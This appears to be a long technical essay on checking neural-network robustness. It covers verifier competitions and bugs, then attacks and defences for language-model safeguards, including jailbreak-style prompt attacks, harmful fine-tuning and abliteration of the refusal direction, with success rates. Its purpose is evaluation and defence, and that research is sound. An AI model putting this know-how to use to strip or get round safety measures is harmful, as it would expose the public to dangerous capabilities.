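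The average correlation is 0.76, but it includes one computed from only two configurations, which can only be 1 or $-1$. The proxy was nearly perfect at $8/255$, where complete verification adds little. For MTL-IBP at $2/255$, where branch and bound adds most to what CROWN can prove, the correlation among ten networks was 0.33, too weak to distinguish from no relationship. The correlation over all 300 trials may be higher, because the finalists had already done well on the proxy. But the final choice is among the finalists, so in this setting the proxy was good enough to find candidates but not to choose the best one.

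The next table compares the single configurations from *CTBENCH* with similar points from the new fronts. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0, now 69.2 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3, now 51.0 / 35.4 | 26.8 / 19.8, now 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1, now 76.3 / 60.9 | 48.3 / 32.6, now 52.5 / 34.4 | 28.4 / 22.1, now 30.8 / 22.2 |
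| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6, now 80.2 / 64.4 | 52.7 / 35.3, now 56.1 / 34.3 | 30.6 / 21.0, now 42.1 / 27.4 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4, now 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.3 / 35.4, now 54.2 / 35.3 | 36.0 / 27.7, now 39.8 / 30.7 |

No method is best in every setting. At $2/255$ and on Tiny ImageNet, the combined front consists entirely of SABR and MTL-IBP networks. SABR is better for high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy, though only by a small margin on CIFAR-10. At $8/255$, all four methods contribute. IBP and CROWN-IBP give the strongest guarantees at higher clean accuracies, and SABR and MTL-IBP do better when certified accuracy is the priority, but the differences are modest throughout. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. They also suspect a limit for this type of training, because IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP perform so similarly on MNIST at 0.3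 per pixel.

The older methods gained a lot from tuning. MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy at $2/255$ was 9.3 points in the original publications but is 3.6 points in the table. Some of this reduction came from improvements to network design and initialisation after CROWN-IBP first appeared.

Results also vary with the random seed used in training. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their chosen configurations with three seeds, some no longer belonged on the front, because their earlier place there was due to a lucky run. The largest standard deviation was about half a point, so they disregard smaller differences. By that standard, the gap between SABR and MTL-IBP in certified accuracy at $2/255$ is negligible.

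#### Tuning on the test set

Kaulen and colleagues tuned these configurations on the test images. They call this practice "clearly problematic" but followed it to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. To measure the effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, and used the test images only at the end. At $2/255$, every front from this search was strictly worse than the front from tuning on the test set, and at $8/255$ the same was true almost everywhere. They conclude that earlier publications substantially overestimated how well these networks do on new images.

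Part of the gap may instead come from the amount of training data. If the networks in the repeated search never trained on the images set aside, they had a fifth less data. Retraining the chosen configurations on all the training images would show how much of the gap this explains. Either way, the accuracies in the table above are probably somewhat too high. The comparison between methods is more reliable, since all four had the same number of trials and the same advantage.

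#### Shorter time limits

Verification took the most time on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$. For MTL-IBP, the search took 237 hours and complete verification of its ten finalists took 1,311. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced verification to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. These are reductions by factors of six to seven, although the paper's main text reports more than an order of magnitude.

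According to the main text, the shorter limit preserved the fronts, but according to an appendix, 100 seconds recovers only most of the configurations on them. Tiny ImageNet needed 250 seconds. Certified accuracy rises with more time, so a developer can use a short limit to choose between models and a long one for the chosen model. A short limit is less suitable for comparing architectures because it can favour small networks, which are quicker to verify.

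### How far to trust the verifier

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. The annual verifier competition gives some idea of how capable and reliable they are. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 benchmarks, and the competition grew to 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in 2026.

α,β-CROWN won the main track of the 2026 competition with 2,344 of 2,400 points, and settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 2,279 points and 3,108 problems. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 1,814 and 1,726 points. These scores are relative to the best tool on each benchmark, so a high score doesn't mean that a tool solved most problems. On a benchmark of 60 problems from networks with certified training,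 chosen to include hard ones, α,β-CROWN got the full 100 points for settling 63% of them.

On the same benchmark, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then CROWN without splitting, found 11 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN. But it proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 27. On networks like these, a developer can expect to gain more from improving the verifier than from improving the attack.

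#### Wrong answers

A tool in the competition gets 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and it loses 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. This rule makes sense because anyone can check a counterexample, but a false proof goes undetected unless another tool finds the violation.

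Ladner and colleagues list 94 penalised answers for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate had 955, and its developer traces invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. The counts include missing counterexamples, so they overstate the number of false proofs. SobolBox probably gave some false proofs. It searches for a network's extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if the search stays within the allowed range, which treats a lower bound as an upper bound. It answered all 21 problems in an image-generation benchmark and received two penalties.

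Two of the benchmarks exist to catch such errors, and a third can reveal them as well:

- **SAT ReLU** turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, into small ReLU networks. The correct answers are known in advance.
- **SoundnessBench** includes networks with built-in counterexamples that PGD rarely finds. Any proof for one of these is false.
- **ReLUSplitter** exists to turn old benchmark problems into harder ones. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. A verifier may run out of time on the rewritten version, but if it proves one version and refutes the other, it has a bug.

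A developer can borrow these ideas by mixing inputs with known counterexamples into every verification run, which takes little effort. If the verifier returns a proof for any of them, something is wrong. The developer can also run the network on random points inside the perturbation set and check that every unit stays within the limits the verifier computed for it. ACT, another tool in the competition, has a check of this kind built in.

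#### Floating-point errors

Rounding affects the deployed network as well as the verifier's bounds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216$ gives 0, because the format cannot store 16,777,217. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. If this sum were a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, the predicted label could depend on the order in which the software adds the terms.

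In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it with an input slightly outside the allowed set, and both answers counted as correct. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraint by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed software they use to run the network also rounds, so borderline cases may give different results in other software.

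Besides leaving a margin for rounding in the bound, a developer should test counterexamples in the software that will run the deployed model. PyRAT's developers state that its results on an ordinary processor account for rounding. If a lot depends on the result, a second verifier with independent code is worth running. A few research groups are building verifiers that output proofs for a separate program to check, and the competition's organisers hope to require this eventually.

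### Symptoms, causes and next checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A supposed upper bound accepts an input with a known counterexample | A bug, rounding, or a mixed training loss that the developer mistook for a bound | Recompute the bound at the full radius with the final weights; test whether sampled points stay within the limits |
| The surrogate rejects most inputs that the verifier proves | A loose bound | Try a tighter relaxation on the finished model before changing the training |
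| The attack and the verifier leave a wide gap | A network that is hard to verify, or a weak attack | Give a random sample of unresolved inputs more time, then try a different attack |
| Accuracy under attack rises with the radius | Gradient masking | Run an attack that needs no gradients |
| The surrogate falls during training but robust accuracy doesn't rise | Training exploits the surrogate's errors, or the gradient belongs to a different loss | Count false passes on recent checkpoints; compare the gradient with finite differences |
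| The false-pass rate is zero | A good surrogate, too few broken inputs, or the same attack on both sides | Calculate the upper limit; find broken inputs with a different attack |
| Two models change places when the time limit changes | One is harder to verify, not necessarily less robust | Compare their full ranges instead of their certified accuracies |
| Results are worse on new data | Tuning on the evaluation data, or a lucky random seed | Tune again on separate data and train with several seeds |
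| Two verifiers disagree | A bug, or a case within rounding error of the boundary | Run the counterexample in the deployed software and in higher precision |

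## Language models, where no exact check is available

No current verifier can determine whether a large language model meets its most important safety conditions. Developers want to guarantee that no prompt makes the model give a forbidden answer, such as instructions for building a weapon. If they publish the weights, they also want to guarantee that nobody can restore a dangerous ability they removed. They can test both conditions only by attacking the model, which gives a lower bound on how badly it can violate them.

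### Stating the conditions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and samples its answer one token at a time. Every possible answer has a probability above zero, so "no prompt elicits a forbidden answer" can only mean that this probability never exceeds some small limit $\tau$. If $X$ is the set of allowed prompts and $F$ the set of forbidden answers, the violation is

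$$v_{\text{prompt}}(\theta) = \max_{x \in X}\ p_\theta(F \mid x) - \tau .$$

An attacker who can add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 to a request has about $10^{90}$ versions to choose from. $F$ also has no formula. Researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful, and that model's mistakes affect every measurement of the violation.

The other condition concerns fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Let $\mathcal{A}_B$ be all fine-tuning runs within a budget $B$, $a(\theta)$ the weights after run $a$, $h$ a score for the harmful ability, and $h_0$ the highest acceptable score. The violation is

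$$v_{\text{tune}}(\theta) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_B}\ h\big(a(\theta)\big) - h_0 .$$

Without a limit on the attacker's budget, every model would fail, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. Even with a limit, the attacker chooses the data, the learning rate, the optimiser and which weights to change.

Checking a condition exactly on a small model doesn't show whether it holds for a large one. A toy model with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and prompts of four tokens has only $10^8$ possible prompts, so all of them can be tried, but the model has no dangerous ability to elicit. Results from attacks on larger models don't extrapolate reliably across sizes either. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, gave Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters the same safeguard. One attack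 succeeded on 38%, 41% and 73% of harmful requests, respectively, and another on 14%, 20% and 6%. Testing only the smallest model would have led a developer to underestimate the first attack's success rate on the largest model and overestimate the second's.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

PGD needs a set in which it can take small steps, and there is nothing between one token and the next. Discrete searches exist, but a single one can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, therefore perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. Each token's vector may move by a distance of up to $\epsilon$, and ten gradient steps look for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes a given harmful answer $\hat y$ most likely. Training then minimises

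$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta) + \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x + \delta),$$

where $y$ is a refusal. The loss also includes a term for ordinary helpful answers, because without it the model may learn to refuse everything. Training took 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on discrete attacks.

This loss is a proxy for the exact condition, for three reasons. First, the ball around each embedding contains vectors that match no token, so training may guard against perturbations that no prompt can produce. Second, the ball leaves out most real prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues set its radius $\epsilon$ to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length, but if embeddings pointed in random directions, the nearest other token would be about 141% of that length away. Third, the loss measures the probability of one harmful answer, while the exact condition covers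 all of them.

If the ball were large enough to contain every token, an exact search over it would give an upper bound for prompts of the same length. But the ball around a harmful request would then also contain every harmless request of that length, so the model would have to refuse them all.

Even so, training on embeddings made models more robust to attacks that use real text. Xhonneux and colleagues report up to 100% robustness against discrete attacks, measured on 40 harmful requests. If an attack fails on all 40, its success rate on similar requests could still be as high as 7%. They also noticed that earlier evaluations used the model's chat format to test safety but not to test usefulness. When both tests used the chat format, R2D2 often refused harmless requests.

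### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the network, to the activations, which are the vectors each layer passes to the next. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb the activations at four layers. They reason that activations represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so a small perturbation may stand in for many different wordings. They again search for a perturbation that produces a harmful answer, and train the model to refuse despite it.

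They combined this with embedding perturbations and tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. The share of successful attacks included:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewording by another language model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Starting the answer on the model's behalf | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
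| Added text found by a gradient-guided search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. After training, the attack that supplies the start of the answer succeeds most often, perhaps because training perturbed only the activations for the prompt.

The latent loss would be an upper bound if the search were exact and the perturbation sets covered every change in the activations that an allowed prompt can cause. But Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the size of these sets, so nothing guarantees that they cover all such changes. The low rates in the table are also averages over requests. Sheshadri and colleagues did break the model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

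The judge adds an error in the other direction by counting some failed attacks as successful. In some cases, by an estimate based on reading the answers, most of the attacks it counted as successful had failed. An attack gives a true lower bound on the violation only if someone has confirmed that the answer is harmful.

### Simulating the attacker's fine-tuning

To make a safeguard survive fine-tuning, developers can run short attacks during training and penalise the result. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They first suppress the dangerous knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method. At each later training step, they copy the model, fine-tune the copy for 64 steps as an attacker would, and compute a tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ on it. The objective is

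$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where the average is over a chosen family of simulated attacks and $L_{\text{retain}}$ preserves ordinary abilities.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ affects how much of an attack the model can disrupt. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high prediction error on dangerous text, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker soon recovered. When they rewarded uncertain predictions on that text instead, the model eventually learned to disrupt all 64 simulated steps.

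The exact gradient of this objective is too expensive. For a single attack step of size $\beta$ on the attacker's loss $A$, the new weights are $\theta' = \theta - \beta \nabla A(\theta)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{TR}}(\theta') = (I - \beta H)\, \nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta'),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $A$. With 64 steps there are 64 such factors, and software has to store or recompute the weights at every step. For 8 billion weights at two bytes each, storing them would take about a terabyte. TAR uses a first-order gradient, which replaces every factor with the identity matrix. It thus treats the attacker's total change to the weights as a constant, much as SAM does with its perturbation.

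Omitting these factors can cause a large error. Suppose an attack moves one weight 5% of the way towards the attacker's preferred value at every step. Shifting the starting weight by 1 then shifts the weight after 64 steps by only $0.95^{64} \approx 0.04$, because the attack undoes most of the change. The first-order gradient is calculated as if the final weight also shifted by 1. Training can therefore strongly favour changes that a longer attack would reverse.

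The harm measured after any simulated attack within the budget, or averaged over several such attacks, is a lower bound on the worst-case harm. TAR's training loss is a proxy, because it combines a stand-in for the measured harm with a retention term. It does not measure harm from attacks outside the simulated family, including longer runs, other ways of updating the weights, and attacks that don't use fine-tuning.

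In the first tests, TAR appeared to resist fine-tuning attacks much better than RMU, an earlier unlearning method. Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. Guessing gives 25%, and the undefended model scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions. RMU lowered this to 31.2%, but the score rose to an average of 64.9% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, each 500 steps long by default. TAR's average after the same attacks was 35.2%, but TAR also lowered the model's score on general knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that the protection varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a few added weights, and against some learning rates not used in training.

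### How independent tests changed the claims

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original attacks on a published TAR model, using the original code and changing only the random seed. Two of the attacks had reportedly failed completely, and the third had recovered about 45% accuracy on the biosecurity questions. For each attack, the best of five runs exceeded 60% accuracy, close to that of the undefended model.

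An attacker can repeat a run and keep the best result, so even an unreliable attack is dangerous. If a single run succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of five runs succeeds 83% of the time.

Averaging over attacks hides failures just as averaging over inputs does. Qi and colleagues examined a version of the TAR paper that reported the mean over 28 attacks. Only two of those attacks used the parameter-efficient method that broke the safeguard.

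They also found that part of TAR's protection came from unstable updates at the start of fine-tuning, which damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Standard ways of stabilising training removed this part of the protection. The simulated attacks had apparently not been varied enough to prevent TAR from relying on this instability.

The knowledge was still in the model. Fine-tuning on the data that TAR was meant to preserve, which should teach nothing about weapons, largely restored the biosecurity score. RepNoise, another defence, lost most of its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. An early TAR model scored 25% in the standard test format but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format. A corrected version fixed this weakness, but it often gave garbled answers to basic biology questions and scored 4.8% on school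 mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% without the defence.

Qi and colleagues quote the original paper as claiming resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The revised paper, which thanks several of them for discussions, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

### Results in 2026

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pair of model and attack, it searched over 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered general ability by no more than 10%. This limit matters because aggressive fine-tuning can produce a model that agrees to everything but is no longer competent enough to help. Without the limit, one model's score on a general test fell from 59% to 18%.

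The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for compliant, specific and convincing answers. Every model's worst score was above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but even before any attack it reduced accuracy on the general test from about 45% to 18%. The model trained with latent perturbations also failed. Larger models were no safer. Under one kind of fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93 and the 8-billion version scored 0.83.

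Other attacks skip fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM, a defence that tries to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general ability. SEAM trains the gradient $g_h$ of the loss on harmful answers to point against the gradient $g_b$ of the loss on harmless ones. An attacker's step $-\beta g_h$ changes the loss on harmless answers by about $-\beta\, g_h \cdot g_b$, which is positive when the gradients are opposed. This argument covers only small steps along $g_h$. One of the attacks Kuo and colleagues used, known as abliteration, instead edits the weights to remove an internal direction associated with refusal, and needs no gradient. The share of harmful requests answered by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, before and after this edit, was:

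| Set of requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13%, then 85% | 2%, then 73% | 5%, then 26% |
| AdvBench | 5%, then 97% | 0%, then 96% | 4%, then 62% |
| HarmBench | 7%, then 97% | 1%, then 93% | 29%, then 33% |

These figures count a request as broken if any of 96 versions of the attack succeeds, so they are sensitive to judge errors. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a request would have a 62% chance of at least one false success in 96 attempts. For SEAM the failure is clearly real, because a single version chosen on separate requests still succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails and 84% of AdvBench. For TAR, the single version succeeded on 6% of BeaverTails and 30% of AdvBench. The TAR results are also inconsistent, because another table in the paper gives 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench for what should be the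 same full search.

TAR's threat model covered only fine-tuning, so these results don't contradict its original claim, but they show that the claim left out an attack that takes little compute. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same objection to most research on tamper resistance, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations without retraining it. Kuo and colleagues propose adding the weight edit to the attacks simulated in training, and report that this lowers attack success rates by 10–20%. This repairs a known gap, but the surrogate still isn't an upper bound.

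### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Qi and colleagues criticize the current methods but accept that these methods may make attacks harder for some attackers. They compare this to a safe rated to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies both the tools and the time.

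Some evidence supports this reply, but most of it comes from weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps and data that was 2% harmful. Under this attack, a tuned version of the Booster defence reduced harm from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Against full-strength fine-tuning, harm was at least 0.82 in every configuration of the two defences they tuned. Defences may also help users who remove safeguards by accident. With the CRL method, average harm after harmless fine-tuning was 0.26 instead of 0.35, with almost no loss of general ability.

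These experiments mostly report how often an attack succeeds at a fixed budget. The argument depends on how much money, time and skill an attacker needs to reach a given level of harm, which the experiments don't measure. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ runs on average, so lowering $p$ from 100% to 20% raises that average from one to five. That might stop a casual user, but it would hardly hinder a well-funded group when a run takes only a few hundred steps.

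Publishing the weights weakens the argument further, because one person who removes the safeguard can share the result, and then nobody else has to repeat the work. If the developer keeps the weights private and serves the model online, every attacker has to get past the safeguard separately, and the developer can watch for repeated attempts and block them. Raising the number of attempts an attack needs is therefore much more useful when the weights are private.

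### Claims that rest on attacks alone

Without an upper bound, the bracket around the exact violation stays open at the top however many attacks fail. This limits what a developer can truthfully say:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "This model can give a forbidden answer" | One example that a person has confirmed |
| "The strongest of these attacks reached a harm score of 0.76" | A record of the attacks, budgets, settings and random seeds |
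| "Prompts drawn from this source succeed less than 0.1% of the time" | About 3,000 independent draws without a success, and a judge that rarely misses harmful answers |
| "This defence makes removal five times as expensive" | The cost of reaching the same harm with and without the defence, using attacks adapted to it |
| "No prompt works" or "the safeguard cannot be removed" | An upper bound, which no current method provides for these models |

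The claim that a model has forgotten how to do something also goes beyond the evidence, since a low test score may only mean that the test failed to bring out the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for filtering dangerous material out of the original training data, leaving less to recover. Fine-tuning could still teach the missing knowledge, so a developer would again have to state which attacks and budgets the claim covers.

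The developer should report the most successful run of each attack across several seeds, and how much ordinary ability the model loses because of the defence. At least some of the attackers should be people who did not build the defence but know how it works. Qi and colleagues found the instability in TAR's protection by studying its mechanism.

For open-weight models, the most informative test may be to remove the safeguards and measure what the model can then do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for this and notes that public disclosures do not suggest that leading open-weight developers run such tests thoroughly. The result is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. But if the model without safeguards is already too dangerous to release, failed attacks on the safeguards are not sufficient reason to publish the weights.
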